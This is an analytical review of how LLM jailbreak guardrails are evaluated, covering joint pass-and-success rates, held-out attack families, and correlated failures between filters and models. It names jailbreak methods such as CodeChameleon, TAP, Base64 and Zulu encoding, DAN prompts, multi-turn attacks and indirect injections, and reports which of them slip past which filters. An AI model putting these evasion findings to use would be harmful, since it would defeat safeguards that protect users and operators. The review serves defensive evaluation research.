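Xin and colleagues aimed to test a language model together with two filters, one before the model and one after it. They collected 417 harmful requests from existing test suites and matched each with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, they paired a request for a bomb-making tutorial with one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved. They tested ten jailbreak methods, seven language models and six filters, with GPT-4 as the judge.

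Their definition counts a jailbreak as successful only if the filter lets through both the prompt and the answer, and the judge rates the answer as fulfilling the harmful request. Such a jailbreak is the language-model counterpart of a fake that gets past both the detector and the verifier.

Their main tables do not report this rate. They give the attack success rate with no filter and, separately, the pass rate for the two checks together, so a reader can only work out a range for it. For example, CodeChameleon, which encrypts the harmful request and includes a program for decoding it, succeeded in 54% of attempts on GPT-4 Turbo with no filter. OpenAI's moderation filter let through 47% of the attempts. The share that both succeeded and passed the filter could be anything from 1% to 47%.

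The joint rate does appear for one model, Mistral-7B, in charts that group the attacks by whether the filter caught them and whether the judge counted them as successful. The next table compares the joint rate with the two separate rates.

| Attack | Filter | Success with no filter | Pass rate | Passes and succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | OpenAI moderation | 98% | 28% | 27% |
| TAP | Llama Guard | 98% | 8% | 8% |
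| TAP | InjecGuard | 98% | 55% | 53% |
| DrAttack | InjecGuard | 67% | 38% | 23% |
| CodeChameleon | OpenAI moderation | 42% | 64% | 13% |
| CodeChameleon | Llama Guard | 42% | 20% | 1% |
| CodeChameleon | GradSafe | 42% | 100% | 42% |

CodeChameleon passes OpenAI's filter more than twice as often as TAP, a method in which a second language model writes and refines the prompts, but it gets harmful answers through only half as often. The pass rate therefore overstates the danger of CodeChameleon relative to TAP. Mistral-7B gives almost every TAP prompt a harmful answer, so nearly all the TAP prompts that pass the filter result in one. It gives most CodeChameleon prompts an answer that the judge considers harmless, which the output filter should let through.

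The filter and the model do not fail independently, so multiplying their separate failure rates does not give the joint rate either. For CodeChameleon and OpenAI's filter, the product would be 27%, about twice the measured 13%.

Several of these charts contradict the main table. In the main table, for example, the filter Prompt Guard catches every CodeChameleon prompt aimed at Mistral-7B, but in a chart of the same experiment it catches none of them at the input. The comparison above therefore uses only charts that agree with the main table to within about a percentage point. A separate experiment in the published version supports the figure for TAP. With OpenAI's filter, 28.4% of ordinary TAP attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded, compared with 97.6% without it.

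This drop is the paper's best evidence for its main conclusion, that success rates measured on unguarded models exaggerate the threat to guarded ones, because it comes from measuring harmful answers directly, with and without the filter. The low pass rates that Xin and colleagues cite are less convincing, because the filters with the lowest pass rates also block many harmless requests.

| Filter | Plain harmful requests caught | Matched harmless requests blocked |
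|---|---|---|
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |

Xin and colleagues name Prompt Guard and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as the filters that stop most jailbreaks at the input. In this test, Prompt Guard also blocked every harmless request, so its low pass rates don't show that it can recognize jailbreaks. This weakens the paper's finding that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak method, since a filter that blocks everything meets that standard. The o3 result is more informative. o3 let through fewer than one attack in ten in every setting, but it blocked one harmless request in seven and took about seven seconds per sample.

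These filters would flag everyday questions less often than the matched requests, which cover the same subjects as harmful ones. But the table leaves out harmless requests that the model itself refuses, which the paper does not measure.

### Pass rate and attack success side by side

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails with its own experiments, reports both kinds of rate for each guardrail. The attack success rate is a joint rate that counts the attacks that get past the guardrail and also draw a harmful answer from the model. GPT-4o scores each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as harmful. The pass rate counts the attacks that the guardrail classifies as safe.

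The study tested 13 guardrail set-ups around Llama-3-8B-Instruct with nine jailbreak methods. This table gives the averages for some of the guardrails that examine the prompt, or the model's internal reaction to it, but not the model's answer.

| Guardrail | Pass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
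| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% |

Llama Guard stopped 30% of the attacks but lowered the attack success rate by only one percentage point. For example, it blocked 437 of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, but the number that worked fell only from 78 to 62. The great majority of the blocked prompts would have failed without it.

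In a test of the guardrail alone, Llama Guard would have received credit for all 437, but the useful figure for a company running Llama-3 is the fall from 78 to 62.

The guardrails also rank differently on the two rates. Gradient Cuff let through the fewest attacks in the table, but GuardReasoner and WildGuard had lower attack success rates. Prompt Guard prevented far more harmful answers than GradSafe, though their pass rates were close.

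One attack, X-Teaming, has a large effect on all these averages. It spreads a request over several turns of conversation, and it succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner. On the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner cut the average success rate from about 15% to under 4%. An average over attack methods depends on which attacks the researchers included, as does the overall error rate of a spoofing detector.

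Wang, Ji and colleagues also tested guardrails that check the model's answer. Used this way, GuardReasoner had the lowest pass rate of all, 14.1%, although its attack success rate was slightly higher than when it checked prompts. Wang, Ji and colleagues suggest that it duplicated the model's own refusals, but a simpler explanation is that the pass rate measures something different for these guardrails. Under the paper's definition, a guardrail that checks answers fails only when it misses harmful content, so letting a refusal through does not count as a pass. Consistent with this, the pass rate and the attack success rate are identical on every attack for the answer-checking versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner. When a guardrail checks prompts, any jailbreak it lets through counts as a pass, even if the model then refuses. The 14.1% is therefore not comparable with the 28.0%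 that GuardReasoner scored on prompts.

The results for Prompt Guard also conflict with those of Xin and colleagues. In their test it blocked every plain request, harmful or not. In the test by Wang, Ji and colleagues, it let through most attacks and blocked fewer harmless prompts than the worst guardrail, which rejected 22.1% of a sample from OR-Bench. Both groups used the same small classifier, which gives separate scores for "jailbreak" and "injection". Xin and colleagues added the two scores and blocked a prompt if the sum exceeded 0.99. If Wang, Ji and colleagues used the scores differently, that could explain the gap. Interpreting a guardrail's error rates therefore requires knowing the rule that turned its scores into decisions.

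### One score or several?

Wang, Ji and colleagues combine five measurements into one score for each guardrail: the attack success rate, the pass rate, the added delay, the added memory use and the false rejection rate. They rescale each measurement so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average the five.

Prompt Guard comes first on this score, largely because it is fast and small. GuardReasoner comes last when it checks prompts, even though it had the lowest attack success rate of all 13 set-ups. A filter that looks for text unlike natural language ranks four places higher, although 23.9% of attacks succeeded with it in place, compared with 23.7% with no guardrail.

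Waibl and colleagues object to composite scores of this kind. They argue that the right balance between safety, speed and price depends on the application, and that a single score hides which guardrail is best for an operator who can tolerate only a certain delay. The ranking above supports their argument. The rescaling is also a problem because it makes each guardrail's score depend on which others are in the comparison. If the researchers added one very slow guardrail, the delay scores of most of the others would rise.

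An operator who has separate figures for attacks caught and harmless prompts blocked still has to weigh one against the other. In the BELLS-O jailbreak tests, GPT-5.2 caught 4.1 percentage points more attacks than GPT-5.4 but blocked 3.4 points more harmless prompts. Suppose that missing one attack is as bad as blocking ten harmless prompts, and that the operator's traffic resembles the test prompts. GPT-5.4 is then the better choice if 5% of prompts are attacks, and GPT-5.2 is better if 10% are.

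The objection to composite scores is therefore strongest when the weights have no meaning outside the formula. The t-DCF and the a-DCF are also single numbers, but their weights are priors and error costs, which an operator can replace. Nobody can say what it means for memory use to matter exactly as much as attack success, as an equal average assumes.

### Guardrails that predict what an agent will do

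Inferring a system's safety from the quality of its guardrail is even harder when the system is an agent, a language model that acts through software or in a physical environment. An agent's action may look safe but cause harm several steps later. Some developers therefore add a "world model", usually another language model, to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether predicting the consequences of actions makes agents safer. They compared agents with no world model, agents that could ask for predictions but didn't have to follow them, and agents behind a guardrail that blocked actions predicted to have dangerous consequences. In the first of two test environments, agents do digital office tasks, and a safety score from 0 to 100 measures how well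 they keep to limits on tools, files and information. In the second, they do simulated household tasks, and the score is the percentage of tasks they are confirmed to have completed safely.

| Agent | Office: no predictions | Office: optional | Office: enforced | Household: no predictions | Household: optional | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
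| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Optional predictions made little consistent difference. The enforcing guardrail raised the safety score of all four agents on office tasks, but on household tasks it helped only Gemini. It also made the agents process about six times as much text per office task and three times as much per household task. GLM's completion score on office tasks fell from 85.7 to 77.3.

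These comparisons vary how much the agent has to heed the predictions. To find out whether the quality of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed their content while keeping the enforcing guardrail in place. With Qwen3.5-27B on office tasks, they obtained these scores:

| What the guardrail supplied | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no guardrail) | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
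| Results from trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |

In the third row, the guardrail reports what the action did in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, instead of forecasting it. This better information did not make the agent safer. It covered only one action at a time, and the agent still broke rules later in the task. The agent scored higher on safety when given irrelevant text than when given real predictions. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from interrupting the agent, regardless of what the guardrail tells it, though the table covers only one agent in one environment.

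Testing the world models alone would not have revealed this. Zhao and colleagues also tested them alone, on recorded tasks, and found that overall accuracy was a poor guide to how many dangers a world model caught. Most actions are safe, so a world model can be right most of the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Several world models caught far fewer dangers when they had to predict more than one step ahead.

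The reversed predictions show why a test of the complete system must also measure whether the system remains useful. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, and ranking by safety score alone would have put it first.

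## How much worse do guardrails do on attacks missing from their training data?

A guardrail's detection rate depends partly on whether its makers trained it on the attacks in the test. To measure that effect, researchers need two versions of the same guardrail, one trained on an attack and one not. Companies don't release such pairs, so the clearest evidence comes from small classifiers that researchers train themselves.

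### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) pooled 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. The attacks included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or other material that a model processes for its user. The harmless prompts included office emails and everyday questions.

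The classifiers were linear probes on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. They were research tools, not shipped products, and they work only if the operator can access the model's internals.

Fomin tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every dataset appears in both training and testing. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all but one dataset, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two similar password datasets, which left 17 rounds.

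Probes on the model Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. At a threshold where the Llama probe blocked 3% of harmless prompts, it caught only 56% of the jailbreaks and 60% of the indirect injections from left-out datasets.

Six of the datasets came with an official test set, so we can make a comparison for each. The table shows the share of prompts the Llama probe classified correctly. The two columns use different samples of each dataset.

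| Dataset | Contents | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
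| Safeguard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe's score fell 25 points on one dataset and 1 point on another when each was left out of training, and its scores with those datasets included did not predict which would fall more. The choice of language model mattered just as much. When Fomin trained the probes without InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those injections and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

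### How a classifier learns where a prompt came from

Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier that can tell the datasets apart can therefore label most of those prompts correctly without recognising an attack. It might learn to label anything laid out like an Enron email as harmless and anything in the style of a particular jailbreak dataset as an attack. This shortcut works in cross-validation, where the test prompts come from the same datasets, but fails on a new dataset.

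Fomin tested whether the activations contain the information needed for this shortcut by training another classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. Using the same activations as the main probe, it was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its accuracy was 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into parts that are easier for people to interpret.

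This result shows only that the shortcut is available. The datasets differ in content as well as style, so a person could also tell an office email from an attempt to extract a password. The fall in accuracy on a left-out attack dataset is also ambiguous, because leaving out the dataset removes both its style and its attack methods from training.

The Enron emails are better evidence because they contain no attacks, so the probe's errors on them can't be due to new attacks. The probe wrongly blocked 0.8% of them when Enron was in its training data and 17.4% when it wasn't. Fomin doesn't explain this rise, but a likely reason is that the two other collections built wholly or partly from emails consist almost entirely of attacks, so removing Enron left the probe with far fewer examples of harmless emails. Mixing attacks and harmless prompts within a dataset reduces the problem but doesn't remove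 it. On five mixed datasets, the average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points.

Fomin also looked for individual features that act as shortcuts. In a linear classifier, each feature has a weight. If *w* is a feature's weight after training on everything and *w₋ᵢ* is its weight after training without dataset *i*, then

retention = the lowest value of *w₋ᵢ* / *w* over all the datasets

A feature's retention is near 1 if the feature is about equally useful whichever dataset is missing, and near 0 if its usefulness came from one dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B, 14 were shortcuts by this definition. The cutoff is arbitrary, and the count would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

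Deleting those 14 features changed the area under the curve by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that they cause the gap. A broader deletion removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset, and it made the probe 1.75 points less accurate on left-out datasets. Deleting 16 random directions made almost no difference. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so a developer can't simply remove one and keep the other. The best of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

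### Leaving out a whole category

The training data may still contain datasets similar to the one left out, so Fomin repeated the test, leaving out all the datasets in a category at once. The table shows the Llama probe's accuracy.

| Category left out | One dataset at a time | Whole category |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (2 datasets) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (2) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
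| Indirect injections (3) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts (5) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations. When only one was left out of the training data, the probe could learn from the other. Leaving out both cut its accuracy by 26.5 points.

The jailbreak result is harder to interpret because jailbreaks also appear outside the two datasets in that category. Jayavibhav and Qualifire, which Fomin classes as mixed, both contain them. If these datasets stayed in the training data, the probe was still trained on plenty of jailbreaks, which would explain why its accuracy hardly changed.

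Removing more training data can even improve accuracy. On LLMail, a set of injections in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points when the other two injection datasets were also left out. Results also vary widely within a category. With one dataset left out at a time, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist of harmful requests. A category label such as "harmful request" or "injection" is therefore little help in predicting how hard a new dataset will be.

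Guardrails sometimes do well on attack families missing from their training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector for prompts designed to make a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of the training data in turn, and the detector caught at least 99.9% of the missing family every time without rejecting any harmless prompts. All four families share the same narrow goal, so a detector can learn to recognise the goal instead of the method. The harmless test prompts also came from the same pool as the harmless training prompts, which made false rejections less likely.

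### Other classifiers with known training data

Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research trained four classifiers on one group of datasets and tested them on another. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* reports these detection rates for the four classifiers and for two released guardrails on the same data.

| Classifier | Trained by the IBM team? | First group of datasets | Second group |
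|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Yes | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| BERT | Yes | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| Random forest (counts words) | Yes | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | No | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | No | 91.6% | 94.4% |

The second group was deliberately new to the first four classifiers. Zizzo and colleagues point out that the division into familiar and new data doesn't apply to guardrails whose training they did not control. But Llama Guard 2 also did worse on the second group, by 24 points, which is a larger drop than any of the four had. Part of the IBM classifiers' drop may therefore have occurred because the prompts were harder, not because they were unfamiliar.

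The second group also contained only 376 attacks, and some of its methods were not new, because the split separated sources but not attack families. For example, the group included prompts that tell a model to play a character called DAN ("do anything now"), and the training data included a collection from a study of the same kind of prompt.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by holding the test fixed and changing the training data. They trained the same guardrail design separately on three datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a guardrail catches most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful. The version trained on ToxicChat scored 82.3, compared with 71.8 for the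 one trained on Aegis 2.0 and 68.0 for the one trained on WildGuardMix. Training on a different dataset therefore lowered the score by 10 to 14 points.

### Released guardrails on disguised requests

Operators mostly use guardrails that somebody else trained. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) rewrote each of 100 plain unsafe prompts in three ways, then ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard on the originals and the three rewritten sets.

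| Form of the request | Blocked by Llama Guard |
|---|---|
| Plain English | 72% |
| Split into pieces for the model to join (SmartGPT) | 50% |
| Hidden in program code (CodeChameleon) | 20% |
| Encoded as a string of letters and digits (Base64) | 12% |

Because the underlying requests are identical, the disguise must have caused the fall. Yang and colleagues call the disguises unseen because guardrail makers typically train on natural language, but they did not check Llama Guard's training data, so the disguises may not have been new to it. A guardrail could also miss Base64 because it can't decode it, even if its makers had trained it on many examples.

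A second experiment makes that explanation less likely. Yang and colleagues updated Llama Guard on examples of ten attacks, one prompt at a time, and after each update tested it on 50 other prompts made with the same attack. Llama Guard typically reached its best detection rate after four examples, and their own guardrail, AdaptiveGuard, after two. Both learned more slowly on requests encoded in Base64 or translated into Zulu.

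So a guardrail trained on these attacks could easily detect most of them. But because the test included no harmless prompts disguised in the same ways, a guardrail that had learned to block all Base64 would have done just as well.

### Ten guardrails on newly written prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten released guardrails on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were written for the study. Many of the new prompts present a harmful aim as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate guardrail overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

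By the paper's totals, the new set also has a much smaller share of harmless prompts (10 of 145) than the public set (500 of 1,300). A guardrail that lets nearly everything through would get most harmless prompts right, so it would appear to do much worse on the new set even if it caught the same share of attacks in both.

The published totals allow a rough correction. The right half of the next table shows the estimated share of harmful prompts that each guardrail caught. The estimates for new prompts are ranges because the paper doesn't report results for the 10 harmless ones separately.

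| Guardrail | All public prompts correct | All new prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard did do worse on new attacks. Llama Guard 3 8B caught roughly a fifth of the attacks in both sets, so the 26-point drop that Young reports for it seems to come almost entirely from the different share of harmless prompts in each set. Young's conclusion that every guardrail did substantially worse on new attacks is therefore too strong.

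Young only partly controlled for novelty. The wording of the 145 prompts can't have been in any guardrail's training data, since Young had just written them, but a guardrail may have been trained on other requests disguised as business or research. Young also did not check the public prompts against any guardrail's training data, although WildGuard's is public. Young suggests that some developers may have trained on the public prompts, but concedes that the results can't prove it.

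The new prompts may also be harder. One is a message from a supposed supplier asking how to get into the company's supplier database. It reads like an ordinary question, so many guardrails would let it through, and an employee might too. With only 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points either way.

Fomin also tested released guardrails on the public datasets. Llama Guard 3 caught 97.4% of the plain harmful requests but only 28.9% of the jailbreaks and 15.2% of the attempts to extract a password. Prompt Guard 2 caught every extraction attempt but only 36.7% of the harmful requests. Fomin did not control whether the attacks were new to the released guardrails, and these differences probably have more to do with each guardrail's purpose than with novelty. Llama Guard's makers built it to recognise harmful content, and a request for a password is not harmful in that sense.

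### Why an outside tester cannot certify an attack as new

In the closed condition of ASVspoof 5, the organisers prescribed the training data and kept the test attacks secret, so they knew that every attack was new to every detector. Guardrail makers choose their own training data and often don't disclose it, so an outside tester may not know whether it included a given attack.

The makers of the guardrail GuardReasoner disclosed their training data, which showed Islam and colleagues that it drew on all three of the study's test datasets. They therefore counted all of GuardReasoner's results as results on familiar data. Without that disclosure, GuardReasoner might have looked unusually good at handling new material.

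Even a full list of training datasets would not show whether a guardrail had already seen an attack. Developers build many guardrails by further training a general-purpose language model, which was already trained on a large part of the internet, including papers and forums about jailbreaks. ASVspoof organisers had the same problem with pre-trained speech models, but they could check for shared speakers and recordings. There is no equally simple way to check whether a language model's training data described an attack.

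### A held-out protocol for jailbreaks

A competition could still control most of this. It would need a common training set, a definition of attack families, a rule for what to leave out, harmless traffic from a new source, and attacks that nobody has published.

With a common training set, every entrant trains on the same prompts and nothing else, as in ASVspoof's closed condition. Entrants would also have to start from the same base model, because a model pretrained on more text about jailbreaks would have an advantage. Differences in score then come from the guardrail's design rather than from who collected the most jailbreaks. The weakness is that the results describe designs, while operators buy finished products trained on other data. A second track could admit finished products and state plainly that the attacks are only presumed to be new to them.

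The choice of training prompts can also determine which attacks are hard to detect. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, show this with MTK, a detector that compares a model's reaction to a prompt with its reactions to 1,600 stored examples. They replaced 200 of the harmful examples with prompts in the style of SAA, an attack that wraps a request in a template and adds a computed string of characters. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other attacks fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA also fell, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Organisers should therefore repeat the test with more than one training set, though this requires every entrant to train again.

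Attack families should be based on how attackers make the prompts, because a guardrail could learn to recognise the method. Ciphers and encodings might form one family, role-play templates another, and prompts that a second language model rewrites until they work a third. The attack names used in the literature are a poor guide to these families. Tehabsim and colleagues list twelve families, but three of them are the same persuasion method with different models writing the text. Two more, PAIR and TAP, both use a language model to refine the prompt, so training a guardrail on PAIR also helps prepare it for TAP.

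Attackers also combine methods. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) range from single tricks to combinations of several, and 19 use a cipher. A strict rule would exclude from training any prompt that uses the held-out method, even in part. That would discard a lot of training data, and people would still disagree about where one method ends and another begins.

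The organisers then have to leave out whole families and whole sources together. If they leave out only the source, other examples of the same method can still enter training, as happened with the DAN prompts in the IBM study. The guardrail can also recognise a collection by its style if only the family is left out. When each method comes from a single collection, the organisers can't tell the two effects apart. They can separate them by applying every method to the same requests, both harmful and harmless, as BELLS-O does.

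Tests also need to control for wording. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) cites evidence that a detector trained only on injections can learn to treat their typical vocabulary as a sign of attack. The paper found no earlier study that controlled both the vocabulary and the position of the injected instruction while also withholding whole attack types from training.

To measure how much worse a guardrail does because an attack family is missing from its training data, each entrant would have to train a second copy that includes the family, and the organisers would test both copies on the same prompts. With only one copy, a low score could mean that the attack is unfamiliar or that it is hard for every guardrail to catch. Testing ten families this way takes eleven rounds of training, ten with one family missing and one with all of them. Fomin's probes needed only minutes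 per round, but eleven rounds could be too expensive for a large guardrail. A fixed split, with some families always in training and others always in the test, needs only two rounds but doesn't measure how well guardrails would catch the training families if those were new.

Ten attack families provide ten observations of how well a guardrail detects a new kind of attack, even if each family contains a thousand prompts. The organisers should therefore publish a detection rate for each family.

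False rejections should also be measured on unfamiliar data. Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds of several detectors to block 5% of Dolly, a collection of instructions written for training models, and then ran them on prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, depending on the language model. Resetting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 it also lowered average detection across the twelve attacks from 96.5% to 57.0%. Testing only on Dolly would have made MTK look both safer and less intrusive than it would be in use.

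The harmless prompts in the test should therefore come from real traffic that no entrant has trained on. Such traffic is hard to get because it contains private information, and someone has to remove the attacks already in it. Tehabsim and colleagues used WildChat as a second source, but a program had assigned its harmless labels. Traffic also differs between operators, so the operator of a coding assistant would still need to measure false rejections on its own users' prompts.

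Private test attacks are the only part of the protocol that also works for finished products. They can come from outside academic papers. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* were submitted to Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of weaknesses, or came from experts at the British and American government AI safety institutes. Anthropic has already seen the bounty submissions, so they could not serve as new attacks in a test of its own guardrails.

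Private attacks are expensive to collect and hard to keep unseen. Testing a guardrail that runs on its maker's servers means sending the prompts to the maker, and the updates by Yang and colleagues suggest that a few examples can be enough for a guardrail to learn an attack. Organisers would therefore have to replace the attacks after each round, which makes results hard to compare from year to year. Secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the labels or spotting an irrelevant clue in the data, but organisers could solve that problem by publishing the attacks after the round.

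If anyone can download a guardrail's weights, a prompt written after their release can't have been in the training data. The method behind the prompt may still be old, as with Young's business requests, so the organisers would have to look for earlier examples. Even if they found none, the guardrail's makers might have had some.

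## Do the guardrail and the language model fail on the same inputs?

Suppose a guardrail lets through 20% of held-out attacks, and the model alone gives harmful answers to 30%. Anywhere from 0% to 20% of the attacks could succeed against the two together, depending on how often the guardrail and the model fail on the same attacks. Multiplying the two rates gives 6%, which is correct only if the failures are statistically independent.

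The same question arises with any use of defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes as having several protections so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. A second protection adds little if it fails whenever the first does.

### The assumption behind the t-DCF

The t-DCF multiplies the detector's error rates by the verifier's, which is correct only if their errors are independent. Kinnunen and colleagues admitted in 2020 that this "may seem somewhat questionable" and gave five reasons for it:

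- The two programs do different jobs.
- Their developers train them on different speakers.
- The verifier compares each recording with one customer's voice, while the detector applies the same model to every recording.
- Different teams or companies may build them, with different methods and training data.
- They usually analyse different acoustic features and use different kinds of classifier.

All five reasons concern the programs. Kinnunen and colleagues concede that the programs' scores may not be independent once both have run on the same recordings. They still assume independence, mainly because it lets one party measure the verifier's error rates and another measure the detector's, even on different data. They recommend that anyone who has both sets of scores check how much the dependence matters.

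Mixing recordings from different synthesisers can by itself make the detector's and the verifier's errors dependent. Suppose half the fakes come from a good synthesiser and half from a poor one. The detector misses 20% of the good fakes and 2% of the poor ones, and the verifier accepts 80% and 10%. If the errors are independent within each group, 16% of the good fakes and 0.2% of the poor ones get past both systems, an average of 8.1%. Multiplying the overall rates, 11% and 45%, gives only 5%. An evaluator can avoid this underestimate by multiplying the rates separately for each synthesiser and then averaging the results.

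The five reasons are weaker for language models. A guardrail that checks prompts reads the same text as the model and looks for the same thing, a harmful request. The guardrail is often a language model itself, and some guardrails base their decisions on the protected model's internal activations.

### Two rates and a correlation

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact relation for two layers that receive the same input:

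joint failure rate = p₁ · p₂ + ρ · √(p₁ · (1 − p₁) · p₂ · (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer fails to stop, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is 0, the failures are independent, and the share of attacks that get past both layers is p₁p₂. If ρ is positive, the layers tend to fail together, and the share is higher. If ρ is negative, each layer tends to stop what the other lets through, and the share is lower.

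If the guardrail misses 20% of attacks and the language model fails on 30%, both fail on 6% of attacks when their failures are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between their failures raises this to 11.5%, nearly twice as many successful attacks. The guardrail is still worth having, because 30% of attacks would succeed without it.

### Three guardrails around Llama-3

*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces guardrails that work on encrypted prompts, so the company running the model can't read what users write. The encryption makes little difference here, since the guardrails made the same decisions as their ordinary versions in 99.7% of cases. The paper tests three of them around Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 2,215 attacks from six families.

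Llama Guard is a separate language model that reads the prompt, while JBShield and GradSafe use information from inside Llama-3. JBShield compares Llama-3's activations with those that harmful prompts and jailbreaks typically produce. GradSafe calculates how Llama-3's parameters would have to change to make it comply, and compares the result with the pattern for known unsafe prompts.

Without a guardrail, the average attack success rate over the six families was 11.0%. The last column shows that figure multiplied by each guardrail's average pass rate.

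| Guardrail | Pass rate | Attack success rate | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

JBShield blocked 23% of attacks in the average family but did not lower the attack success rate. GradSafe blocked 38% and lowered it by 0.2 points.

Part of the gap between prediction and result comes from averaging over families, as in the example of the two synthesisers. ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, had the highest success rate of the six, and every guardrail let through at least 98.5% of its attacks. Multiplying the two rates within each family and then averaging gives predictions of 9.2% for JBShield, 8.0% for GradSafe and 4.9% for Llama Guard, which are closer to the results but still too low.

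The averages also give every family the same weight, although one has 1,000 prompts and three have only 100. AutoDAN succeeded twice in 100 attempts without a guardrail and once with GradSafe, so a single prompt halved its success rate. Counting individual attacks is more informative. The published percentages imply that 297 of the 2,215 attacks worked on the unguarded model, and that the guardrails blocked the following numbers:

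| Guardrail | Attacks blocked | Blocked attacks that would have worked | Number expected if failures were independent within each family |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBShield | 190 | 0 | 18 |
| GradSafe | 607 | 3 | 71 |
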